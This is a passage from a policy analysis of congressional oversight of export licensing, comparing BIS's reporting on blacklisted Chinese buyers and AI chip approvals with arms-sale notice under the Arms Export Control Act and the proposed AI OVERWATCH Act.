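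ArentFox Schiff's *Bill Requiring Commerce to Report Export License Application Information to Congress Proceeds* pointed out the gap for subsidiaries before the bill became law. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would apply the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed companies own by half or more. But BIS suspended the rule that November during trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. Even if the rule takes effect, it may not widen the report, because the law covers companies "included on" a list and the rule would restrict subsidiaries without adding them to one.

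The report also has a gap for data centers outside China. Malaysia is not a D:5 country, so the report would not include a license required under the November 2026 remote-access rule for a data center there, whoever the tenants were.

The Entity List is a poor guide to which sales are sensitive. Advanced chips need a license for any buyer in China, so listing a company mainly adds a requirement for more ordinary goods. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS said when it published its data that year that the growing number of China-related applications were mostly for commercial items, less sensitive than those under countrywide controls. So the law makes BIS report many of the less sensitive applications and leaves out most applications for AI chips.

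BIS also controls how much it has to report, because it chairs the committee that decides which companies go on the list. There were 465 additions to the list in 2023. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the government had held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had judged to be security risks. The report to Congress does not cover companies that are not on the list.

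### The general report and its totals

BIS had to send Congress a yearly report even before 2025. The U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress* requires it by December 31, covering the fiscal year that ended in September. The report is public and covers everything BIS does, so it includes only a few licensing figures.

The fiscal 2025 edition's total of about 30,500 applications combines AI chips for China with laboratory equipment for Germany, and does not separate approvals, denials and applications that BIS returned. The average processing time of 62 days covers only applications that BIS finished, so a difficult application that officials set aside for a year does not affect the average until they decide it. BIS described the 62 days as about the same as the 60 days in 2024, but the average in 2023 was 38 days.

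The section on blacklisted companies is even shorter, at three sentences. ECRA requires a summary of approved applications for "proscribed persons". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, mostly SMIC and Huawei. It said that from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025 it granted 16 new ones, only for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries.

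Licensing did fall, from about 44 licenses a month to fewer than two. But the figures leave out the goods, their value, and every application that BIS refused. Licenses generally last four years, so many of the 2,100 could still have been valid in 2025 unless BIS had revoked them, and exporters could have kept shipping under them. The 16 licenses also exclude any for Alibaba or other buyers not on the blacklist. A legislator could read that licensing for Chinese blacklisted companies had nearly stopped and not suspect that BIS was about to approve almost 880,000 AI chips for China.

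The dates are also hard to match. Fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025. BIS seems to use calendar quarters, because the same report places the autumn government shutdown in the fourth quarter of 2025. If so, the count of 16 leaves out the first half of the fiscal year and includes three months after it ended.

The report was also late. It was due on December 31, 2025, but it mentions a $252 million penalty against the equipment maker Applied Materials from February 2026 and the March 2026 indictment of three people accused of smuggling Super Micro servers to China, so BIS finished it at least two months after the deadline. By then the agency had also issued the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales. The report lists the enforcement cases among BIS's continuing successes but does not mention the rule.

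### The first report and the July 2026 letter

The first report under the new law was due by August 19, 2026. As of early December, there is no public evidence of whether BIS delivered it. This is only weak evidence that BIS failed to deliver it, because most of the contents are confidential and neither committee has to announce that a report has arrived. The records that the House committee released in November came from other sources, including a BIS summary dated May 11.

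There was reason to expect a delay. On July 29, three weeks before the deadline, Elizabeth Warren sent Lutnick and Kessler a letter about BIS's staffing and performance, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Among other things, she requested the general report for 2024, which was long overdue and which she apparently still had not received.

Warren alone signed the letter. It cited a Government Accountability Office finding that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, and press reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. BIS had processed 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than its average for 2019 to 2023. Warren asked how many employees had left BIS since January 20, 2025, how many applications BIS had received and how many it had processed, and whether Kessler was personally reviewing them. She also asked whether the committees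 that settle disagreements between departments were still meeting. The letter set a deadline of August 12.

The staffing figure covers the whole department, so BIS's own losses may be larger or smaller. Miller & Chevalier also describe "significant personnel turnover" at the bureau, but note that it received an extra $44 million for fiscal 2026 and began hiring. That money was for enforcement, so it may do little for the officials who process licenses or compile reports about them. The letter is inconsistent about the Entity List. It states that BIS had made no additions since October 2025, then asks why there had been only four in 2026. Miller & Chevalier counted none in the first half of that year, which supports the first statement. The figure of four probably refers to BIS's notices in the Federal Register.

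Warren made the requests in the July 29 letter simply as the committee's ranking member. She had invoked the committee's legal right to license information in a separate letter six days earlier. That right covers information BIS obtains under the export rules, but probably not BIS's staff numbers.

### Is a report better than a right to ask?

As a matter of law, Akin Gump is right that the act gives the committees nothing they could not already have requested.

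Still, a committee has to know what to ask for. It requested data on Huawei and SMIC because both were famous, and a less well-known buyer could go unnoticed for years. A yearly list shows the committee names it has never heard of, and the committee can then use its older right to request the full files. The report is also due whether or not the chairman is interested, and its categories stay the same, so staff can compare one year with the next. Brian Mast told the House in 2025 that licensing data "can be difficult for Congress to gain access to", and McCaul's dispute with BIS supports that. A legal deadline lets a committee object to a missing report without first negotiating over what it wants, though it does not guarantee delivery.

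The law could also change what exporters do. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer*, Luciano Racco of the law firm Foley Hoag expected some companies to think harder before applying to sell to a listed buyer, because the application would now draw attention in Congress and might leak. He also predicted longer waits for these applications and more inspections. If so, the report could reduce sales without any action by legislators, but it would deter legitimate sales along with risky ones.

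All these benefits depend on the buyer being in the report. The committee still had to ask about the AI chips that BIS approved in 2026. Congress could close most of that gap by changing the "and" between the two conditions to "or", as in the Senate bill. BIS would then have to report every application for a buyer in China, which would mean far more work for a bureau that was already behind.

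## Arms sales: notice to Congress before the sale

The yearly report Congress receives on blacklisted companies covers decisions BIS has already made. For large weapons sales, Congress has required advance notice since 1974. The rules are now in section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act, and the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would copy them for AI chips. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by voting against it under this process, but several sales shrank, stalled or lapsed after legislators objected. Since 2019 the executive has skipped the waiting period more and more often.

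### Government sales and company sales

The United States sells weapons abroad in two ways. In a government sale, the Defense Department buys the weapons from the manufacturer and sells them to a foreign government under a contract called a letter of offer and acceptance. In a company sale, the manufacturer sells directly to the buyer and needs an export license from the State Department, much as Nvidia needs one from BIS. Section 36, titled *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports* in the U.S. Code, covers both. The president must notify the Speaker of the House, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before the government issues the letter or the license.

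Only sales above certain values require notice to Congress. The thresholds below come from *Arms Sales* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

| | NATO, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | All other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Major defense equipment, such as fighter jets | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defense articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
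| Design and construction (government sales only) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (company sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Waiting period | 15 days | 30 days |

The waiting periods are measured in calendar days and continue during a recess. Congress can block a sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval within the period. Otherwise the executive may proceed.

Congress set the $14 million and $50 million thresholds in 1981. Prices have more than tripled since then, so the law now covers sales that Congress would have considered too small in 1981. The thresholds had not changed by May 2026. *Amendments to Arms Export Control Act* (Zinke, 2026), a Montana congressman's proposal from June, would raise the $14 million threshold to $30 million and the $25 million threshold to $55 million. The first increase would be less than inflation since 1981, while the second would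 exceed inflation since 2002, when Congress set the $25 million threshold. Both would remove many sales from the notice process. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objected to a bill with the same aim because sales below the thresholds would also avoid the informal negotiations that come before formal notice.

### What Congress and the public learn

The notice for a government sale names the buyer, describes the items, and gives their number and the price. It must also state how sensitive the technology is and why the sale is justified despite that. Either committee can then ask for up to 16 further kinds of information, including the contractors' names, the delivery dates, the buyer's intended use and the likely effect on the military balance in the region.

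Sales to Middle Eastern countries other than Israel also need a finding that they will not harm Israel's "qualitative military edge" over its enemies. The planned sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia will need this finding. Congress had not yet reviewed that sale as of September 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (Morganbesser, 2026).

The notice for a company sale is shorter. It gives the country, the value and a description of the items, and the committees can request an analysis of the effect on arms control.

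Most of the information in these notices becomes public. Section 36(f) requires the president to publish the full unclassified text of every notice in the Federal Register. The State Department (2026) published 49 notices of company sales in one batch in February 2026, so Congress had probably received some of them a while earlier. Notices of government sales also go online. They have appeared on the State Department's website since February 2026, according to *Major Arms Sales* (2026), a page by DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs those sales. The president may classify the price and the details of the description only if publishing them would clearly harm national security, and must explain the harm to Congress. Any senator can still read the classified annex in the Foreign Relations Committee's office, according to the Congressional Record, which prints the notices.

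Some information about company sales below the thresholds is also public. Section 38(e) of the act covers arms licenses with the same confidentiality clause that keeps chip licenses secret (section 1761(h) of ECRA), but adds an exception that chip licenses do not have. Officials may not withhold the names of the countries, or the types and quantities of arms licensed, unless the president determines that releasing them would be "contrary to the national interest".

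Both laws use the same phrase, but for arms the president must find a reason to keep the basic facts secret, while for chips a full congressional committee must find a reason to publish them. If section 38(e) had covered BIS's approvals of AI chips for China, anyone could have asked in the spring of 2026 which models BIS had licensed and how many. The names of Tencent and Alibaba could still have stayed secret, because the exception to secrecy does not mention buyers.

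The committees do learn who the buyers are. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, the president must send Congress a list of licenses for major defense equipment sold for $1 million or more, with the quantity, the price and the end user's name and address. This list covers buyers in every country, while BIS's new yearly report covers only certain blacklisted buyers.

BIS already has some experience with advance notice. When the government moved some military items from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, Congress kept the notice requirement for major defense equipment among them. The Commerce Department must also notify Congress before it issues certain licenses for semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more, so a large order of rifles can require more notice than $2 billion worth of AI chips.

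### Tiered review and holds

The committees usually hear of a sale before they receive formal notice. In a letter to Senator Hubert Humphrey on February 18, 1976, the Defense Department promised Congress preliminary, classified notice of proposed sales. The State Department now handles this stage and has called it "tiered review" since 2012. The two committees receive each case 20 to 40 days before formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. For a company sale, the department also sends them the license application as soon as it arrives. If this review and the formal notice period both run their full length, the committees have 50 to 70 days to consider a sale to a country outside the allied group.

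The State Department asks the chairman and ranking member of each committee, four people in all, to clear the sale. Their staff can ask questions, request assurances or propose changes. Tina Kaidanow, a State Department official, told the House in 2017 that the process was confidential to protect relations with the buyer. A foreign government would rather concede a point in private than have the Senate debate its human rights record.

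A leader who objects can place a hold, which requires no vote and has no time limit. The State Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify" a sale while a hold is in place, but that nothing prevents it from doing so. One member of the minority can therefore stop a sale that majorities in both chambers would approve, but only while the executive respects the custom.

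For example, on September 16, 2026, Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, announced that he would not clear the sale to Israel of 40,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each. He said the administration had not given enough assurance that Israel would use the bombs lawfully and protect civilians in Gaza and Lebanon (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Places Hold on Trump Administration’s $2.8 Billion Bomb Sale to Israel*, 2026). His Senate counterpart, Jeanne Shaheen, had been blocking the sale since July, according to Everett and Mueller's *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* (2026).

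It is unclear how long the holds had delayed the sale. *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, dates the informal notice to September 15, which does not fit with a hold that began in July. If Everett and Mueller are right, the administration had waited about two months for a senator it could legally ignore. The Associated Press expected Meeks's hold to have little effect because Secretary of State Marco Rubio could declare an emergency. There is no public report of the outcome.

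### Why the president can veto the veto

Congress originally gave itself a much stronger power. Under the 1974 law, it could stop a sale with a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and does not go to the president.

The Supreme Court undermined this arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had suspended his deportation. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such a suspension by itself, and in 1975 the House did so. The Court ruled 7 to 2 that the House had no such power. It reasoned that Congress is making law when it changes someone's legal rights, and that the Constitution requires both chambers to pass such a measure and then present it to the president, who may sign or veto it.

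The old arms-sale procedure met half of this requirement, since both chambers had to vote but the resolution did not go to the president. In February 1986 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. To stop a sale against the president's wishes, Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so 34 senators are enough to uphold a veto if all 100 vote.

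The act makes it easier to get a vote in the Senate. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not reported on a resolution within ten days, any senator who supports it can move to bring it to the floor, and the rules limit debate. The wait is five days for government sales to the allied group, but it remains ten days for company sales to those countries, so ten of the 15 days can pass before a senator can make that motion. The House has no equivalent procedure. A resolution gets priority there only if the Foreign Affairs Committee reports it, so the committee's majority can decline to act on it.

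### A missile sale to Saudi Arabia, day by day

The new rule was tested within two months. On April 8, 1986, President Reagan formally proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, an anti-aircraft missile that one person can carry and fire.

| Date in 1986 | Days since notice | What happened |
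|---|---|---|
| April 8 | 0 | Reagan notified Congress |
| May 6 | 28 | The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale |
| May 7 | 29 | The House voted 356 to 62 to block it |
| May 8 | 30 | The waiting period ended |
| May 21 | 43 | Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the Stingers |
| June 5 | 58 | The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short of two-thirds |

Under the rule that *Chadha* had undone, the sale would have ended on May 7, a day before the deadline, although some members might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive. The sale went ahead, and the Sidewinder and Harpoon missiles went to Saudi Arabia.

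Thirty days is also very little time. Both chambers moved about as quickly as they ever do on a contested question, and Reagan's veto still came two weeks after the period had ended. Congress can still stop a sale by passing an ordinary law at any point until delivery. But once the government has signed a contract, canceling it may offend the buyer and oblige the United States to pay for breaking it.

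On the day of the veto, Reagan wrote to Robert Dole, the Senate majority leader, that he was dropping the Stingers, the weapon that worried Congress most. The veto survived by a single vote, so the concession may well have saved the rest of the sale.

### The record of votes, and sales that changed

Members of Congress introduced 274 resolutions of disapproval between 1974 and mid-2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act*. Of these, 172 were older-style concurrent resolutions and 102 were joint resolutions. The total is probably nearer 300 by now. None of the 274 stopped a sale. The Congressional Research Service describes four that passed both chambers, one in 1986 and three in 2019, and presidents vetoed all of them. Most of the others failed earlier, as in December 2020, when the Senate refused to take up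 resolutions against selling F-35s and armed drones to the United Arab Emirates.

The 1986 sale is the clearest case of a sale that changed after Congress objected, but there are others.

In 1981 Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia AWACS radar planes and other equipment. The House voted against the sale on October 14. This was before *Chadha*, so a Senate vote against the sale would have blocked it. Reagan made written commitments about the sale, and on October 28 the Senate rejected the resolution to block it. Four years later Congress made the commitments binding by requiring the president to certify that they had been met before the planes could be delivered. Aircraft can take years to deliver after a sale, and this delay gave legislators a second chance to impose conditions.

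In 2016 the United States offered Pakistan eight F-16 fighters. A resolution to block the sale failed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that March. However, legislators also objected to using American military aid, which Congress controlled, to help pay for the planes, and in May a State Department spokesperson said the government had told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan evidently didn't want the planes at full price, and it let the offer expire later that month.

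The act also provides for notice after a sale is approved. Since 2014, the chairman and ranking member of either committee have been entitled to 30 days' notice before a government sale ships, if they request it jointly. If the weapons have become more capable than the original notice described, the president must report this to Congress at least 45 days before delivery.

### How the executive gets around it

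The president can skip the waiting period by stating in the formal notice that an emergency requires an immediate sale. The notice must describe the emergency and justify the decision in detail. However, section 36 does not define an emergency, and nobody outside the executive has to agree that there is one.

Before 2019, presidents had used this clause for Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used it for 22 pending transfers at once, to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. One was an agreement to make parts for guided bombs in Saudi Arabia. Setting up production abroad is a long-term project, so it is hard to see why that agreement could not have waited 30 days.

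The Senate passed 22 resolutions against the transfers on June 20. The House passed three of them on July 17, President Trump vetoed those on July 24, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes on July 29. Even without the emergency, the ordinary 30-day notice period would have ended on June 23, more than three weeks before the House voted.

These are the emergency notices since then, as listed by the Congressional Research Service. The May 2026 notices come from a later edition, as reported by Legis1.

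| Date | Buyer | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023 (twice) | Israel | Tank and artillery ammunition |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Air-defense support, three rocket launchers |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bulldozers, bombs and guidance kits |
| March 2026 | Israel, United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Kuwait | Bombs, radars, missiles, aircraft support |
| May 2026 | Israel, United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar | Guided rockets, air defense |

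When President Biden's administration bypassed Congress for the second time in December 2023, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) called such decisions rare. They are no longer rare. Rubio declared emergencies for five countries in the spring of 2026 alone. Ukraine plainly needed ammunition at once in 2022, and Gulf states under threat may need air-defense equipment just as quickly, but emergency sales of bulldozers are harder to justify.

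A sale justified by an emergency can also be used long afterward. In February 2025, 13 months after the emergency that had justified the December 2023 artillery sale, the new administration used that sale to send Israel another 10,000 rounds.

The State Department can override a hold without declaring an emergency. In February 2025, three weeks before Rubio's first emergency declaration, it formally notified Congress of a large weapons package for Israel even though Meeks still had a hold on it. Congress kept its 15-day waiting period, but Meeks lost any say over the contents of the package. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* called the disregard of tiered review "a serious blow", because holds are among Congress's few practical tools. An emergency declaration bypasses Congress more completely because it also removes the waiting period, but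 overriding a hold takes away the stage at which legislators have the most influence.

The Foreign Assistance Act also lets the president set aside the arms-sale rules for up to $750 million of sales a year, and up to $500 million for any one country. The president must first determine that this is vital to national security and consult the committees.

### A failed veto or an early warning?

If the purpose of section 36 is to let Congress stop sales, it has failed for half a century. The required votes are nearly impossible to get, the waiting period is shorter than Congress needs, and the executive can waive it. Legis1 says the review periods have become "optional delays".

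Counting votes understates what the process achieves, as Khawam's point about quiet withdrawals suggests. Sales likely to provoke serious opposition may never have reached formal notice, so the resolutions mostly concern sales the executive was confident of making. The Congressional Research Service concludes that objections have changed the timing and composition of some sales and "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing others. The Stimson Center goes further and credits holds with preventing sales in recent years on human rights and humanitarian grounds.

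This more favorable reading is hard to confirm because its best evidence is confidential. Outsiders cannot tell a sale that a hold prevented from one that nobody proposed. The documented cases are few, and in each the president needed something from Congress. Reagan needed senators' votes in 1981 and 1986, and the sale to Pakistan depended on American aid money. Early warning seems to work well when legislators also have some other leverage. Rubio's emergency sales in 2026 needed no votes, and there is little sign that objections changed them.

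The process has worked much better as a source of information, though, than as a check on sales. An emergency declaration removes the wait, but the president must still send Congress the notice and publish the unclassified part. The public knew in December 2023 that Israel was getting tank ammunition, and in March 2026 that Kuwait was getting radars. Even when the executive bypasses the arms process, Congress learns more, and sooner, than it does about chips. BIS approved almost 880,000 AI chips for China without any comparable notice, and the public got the total six months after the bureau had compiled it.

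Congress could strengthen the process by writing tiered review into law, with a fixed period for the committees to examine each case, or by defining an emergency more narrowly. It probably could not give the hold legal force. Under *Chadha*, a single chamber cannot overrule the executive without passing a law, so a statute giving that power to one committee leader would be even less likely to survive. The hold has been the most effective part of the system partly because it is informal, but that informality also allows an administration to ignore it.

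## The AI OVERWATCH Act: arms-sale notice for AI chips

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to tell Congress about a proposed sale of AI chips and then wait 30 days before approving it, roughly as the State Department does for large weapons sales. If the act had been law in early 2026, two committees would have seen each of BIS's 21 approvals of AI chips for China before the approval took effect. In early December 2026, leaders in both chambers agreed to put the act into the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law as of December 5.

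The act exists in three full texts. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) (H.R. 6875) in December 2025. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) (S. 4456) in April. In June, Mast offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which combines the two bills, as an amendment to the House defense bill. Press reports describe the version that leaders have since agreed on as Banks's bill with some changes.

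### Chips that need notice and chips BIS must refuse

All three texts would require a license for any "covered" chip going to a company that is located in a "country of concern" or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. Covered chips going to a Tencent data center in Malaysia would therefore need a license. All three texts list China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. H.R. 6875 adds Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The later texts drop Venezuela and let the Secretary of State add other countries from Country Group D:5.

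The bill would cover a chip if BIS already controls it as an advanced AI chip, or if it exceeds any of several limits on processing power and on how fast it exchanges data with memory and other chips. The H200's processing power is about three times the main limit. The data-speed limits would catch weaker chips such as the H20. Because the limits would be in the statute, BIS could neither end the notice duty by reclassifying a chip nor issue a general license covering many sales at once. The bill would exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, although a determined buyer can put gaming cards in a server.

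S. 4456 and the June amendment also create a class of "restricted" chips, for which BIS must refuse every license. A chip is restricted if its total processing performance is 21,000 or more, or if it packs a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are over the limit, but the H200, at about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, at just under 21,000, are not. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the limit drops to 4,800. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limit. It also means that the notice system would mostly apply to chips already on sale by then, and these will matter less each year.

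S. 4456 sets no end date for its ban on Blackwell-class chips. It bars BIS from changing the limits until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national AI strategy. A July press report on Senator Jim Banks's website (*Tech*, 2026) described the defense-bill version as cutting the ban from two years to 18 months. If the defense bill keeps the structure of S. 4456, BIS would gain the power to raise the limit after 18 months, with the approval of a majority of the interagency committee that settles licensing disputes, but the ban would not expire automatically.

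### What BIS must certify

At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a copy of the application. The package must give the number and type of chips, the end user and all the license conditions. BIS must also certify that:

- the sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" for ensuring that the buyer has not supported the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, and will not;
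- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips for American buyers; and
- the sale will not reduce America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.

The committees would get the analysis behind each certification and an assessment of how the sale affects American leadership in AI. The package would also have to include any differing view from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. No committee learned this much about any license in the November 2026 release.

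Some of these certifications are nearly impossible to make if read literally. Any large sale of chips to China adds to China's computing power, and so narrows the American lead at least slightly. S. 4456 adds a requirement to certify that the government "has no information indicating" that the buyer supports the Chinese military. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is that kind of information, and it now includes Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, so an official could hardly sign honestly for any of them. ECRA keeps most licensing decisions out of court, so only the committees could object if an official signed anyway.

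### Old licenses, a missing deadline and no emergency clause

The act would end every existing license for covered chips to these buyers on the day it became law. Exporters seem to have shipped only a small part of the chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, so most of the approved sales would lose their licenses.

BIS would then have to refuse all new licenses until 14 days after Commerce delivers the strategy. None of the texts sets a deadline for the strategy. That is usually a weakness in a reporting law, as BIS's late yearly report suggests. But here exporters would have a reason to press Commerce to finish, because a delay would hold up their sales.

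None of the three texts contains an emergency waiver. A president can declare an emergency and send bombs to Israel without waiting for congressional review, but under these texts could not do the same with H200 chips for Tencent. Press accounts of the defense-bill version do not mention a waiver either, but that is weak evidence until Congress publishes the text.

The biggest difference between the versions is what Congress can do with its 30 days.

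| | H.R. 6875 (December 2025) | S. 4456 (April 2026) | Mast's amendment (June 2026) | Defense-bill version, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before approval | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days |
| Chips BIS must refuse | None, after the strategy arrives | Blackwell class and most new chips | Blackwell class and most new chips | Blackwell class, for at least 18 months |
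| Joint resolution to block a license | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Congress gets a "window to block" |
| Fast-track votes | Yes, as for arms sales | No | No | Not reported |
| Existing licenses | End | End | End | Not reported |
| Emergency waiver | None | None | None | None reported |

H.R. 6875 takes its Senate fast-track procedure directly from the 1976 arms export law. Under S. 4456, BIS must wait, but Congress gets no special procedure for acting during that time. Members could still introduce an ordinary bill, which a committee chairman could ignore and a minority of senators could block. The June amendment restores the joint resolution without the fast track, so the resolution would face the same obstacles.

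None of the texts provides for publishing the notices, although publication is the part of the arms-sale system that has worked best for the public. The act would become part of ECRA, whose confidentiality clause would cover the notices. The June amendment allows a joint resolution to name the buyer and the number of chips, but no other licensing information. Most of the 535 members who could vote on a resolution might know only those two facts.

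### From the committee to the defense bill

Nvidia had already defeated a related measure. In 2025 Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia, with the White House's support, lobbied to keep it out of that year's defense bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators that December. According to Fortune (2025), Huang said China would not accept weaker chips and that the United States should "offer the most competitive chips we can".

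Mast introduced H.R. 6875 two weeks later, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), describes the bill as codifying requirements from BIS's H200 rule. BIS issued that rule after Mast had introduced the bill, so the committee probably changed the text before voting. In the announcement, Mast complained that companies like Nvidia were asking to sell "millions" of chips to Alibaba and Tencent. He therefore had some idea of the demand, from either BIS or the press, ten months before the committee published the figures. With prior notice, he would also have known what BIS intended to approve.

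S. 4456 had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. On July 14 Banks's office announced that the bill was in the Senate's defense bill, as part of a package of agreed changes. On the same day the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on the defense bill, which was short of the 60 votes it needed, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the cost. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). (NDAA stands for National Defense Authorization Act, the formal name of the defense bill.)

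The administration had taken no public position on the chip bills by mid-July. In September, Nvidia and AMD were still asking the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). But government policy was becoming stricter, and in November BIS issued its rule on remote access. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed. He gave it on December 3, and Politico called this his first sign of support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

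Huang testified to Scott's committee on the same day, after declining to in June. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against "my bill" and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang did not recall the comment, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If Nvidia has changed its position, the change costs it less than it would have a year earlier, because it has stopped shipping H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from there.

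The agreed package also contains the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making machines. As of December 5, the two chambers still had to pass the final defense bill and send it to Trump. Bloomberg expected the text within days, according to Faisal. The AI OVERWATCH Act has a much better chance as part of this bill than it would have alone, because Congress has enacted a defense bill every year for more than half a century, even when presidents vetoed one.

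### One H200 license on the calendar

Suppose the act is law and Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. BIS reviews the application in about 62 days, its average time.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 15 | Commerce sends the strategy to the two committees |
| March 1 | The temporary ban ends and Nvidia applies |
| May 3 | BIS finishes its review and sends the committees the certifications |
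| May 13 | Under H.R. 6875, a senator can first try to force a joint resolution out of committee |
| May 20 | Last practical day to send the resolution to the president |
| June 2 | BIS may approve the license |

May 20 is the last practical day to pass a resolution because the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president waits until June 1 to veto it, Congress has one day to override. Supporters would therefore have a week, from May 13 to May 20, to get the resolution through both chambers. In 1986, Congress took 29 days to pass its resolution against the Saudi missile sale.

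After June 2, Congress could still pass a law to stop the sale. But Nvidia could begin shipping within weeks, so Congress would have much less time to impose new conditions than it had with the AWACS planes.

Under the summer rule in S. 4456, if BIS sends a notice on July 9, it can approve the license on August 8, when Congress is normally in recess. If it sends the notice a day later, it must wait until September 8. An administration that wants a quiet approval therefore has a reason to file by July 9. The rule also does not cover the winter recess, so the waiting period for a notice sent on December 18 would end on January 17.

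### How many notices a year

BIS approved 21 applications between December 19, 2025, when Nvidia applied to sell chips to Tencent, and May 11, 2026. At that pace it would approve about 54 a year, and the Act would require a notice for each approval but not for denials.

The number of notices could be higher. Companies asked for 3.44 million chips in the same period, and the average approval covered about 42,000. If the other applications were of similar size, BIS received about 82 in all, or 210 a year, which would be the number of notices if it proposed to approve every one. That is probably too high, because the total may count some of Tencent's demand twice and a ban on newer chips would reduce the number of applications. But both estimates leave out weaker covered chips, buyers in other countries of concern, and Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere.

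| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Chip notices, if BIS approves at the pace of early 2026 | about 54 |
| Chip notices, if BIS proposes to approve every application | about 210 |
| Arms-sale notices | probably around 100 |
| All BIS license applications, 2025 | about 30,500 |

The arms figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The State Department published 49 notices of company sales in a single batch in February 2026, and the Pentagon's agency for arms sales typically lists several dozen government sales a year. On that estimate, there would be between half and twice as many chip notices as arms notices, but they would cover less than 1 percent of BIS's applications. Congress already handles a comparable number of arms notices, and BIS would not have to prepare certifications for its other applications.

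The committees' workload depends on how carefully they review each notice. If one analyst needs five working days to check a buyer, question BIS and brief the members, 54 notices would take slightly more than one full-time analyst and 210 would take nearly five. The majority and the minority would each want their own analysts, so a committee would need two to ten people. It would have four to 17 cases open at any time.

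The cases would arrive unevenly, however. Exporters could not usefully apply during the temporary ban, and those who had lost their old licenses would have to apply again. Most would file as soon as the ban ended, and the certifications might reach the committees together about two months later.

Analysts would not need a clearance to read the applications. But they would probably need a high-level one to read the dissent of the Director of National Intelligence or the evidence that a buyer works with the Chinese military, which are the parts most likely to change a member's mind. House Foreign Affairs already receives arms-sale notices and has staff who can handle classified files. Senate Banking would have less experience to build on, because in the Senate those notices go to the Foreign Relations Committee. The texts provide no money for staff at House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking.

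### Small orders and split orders

The act has no minimum size. BIS would have to prepare the same certifications for one server as for 150,000 chips.

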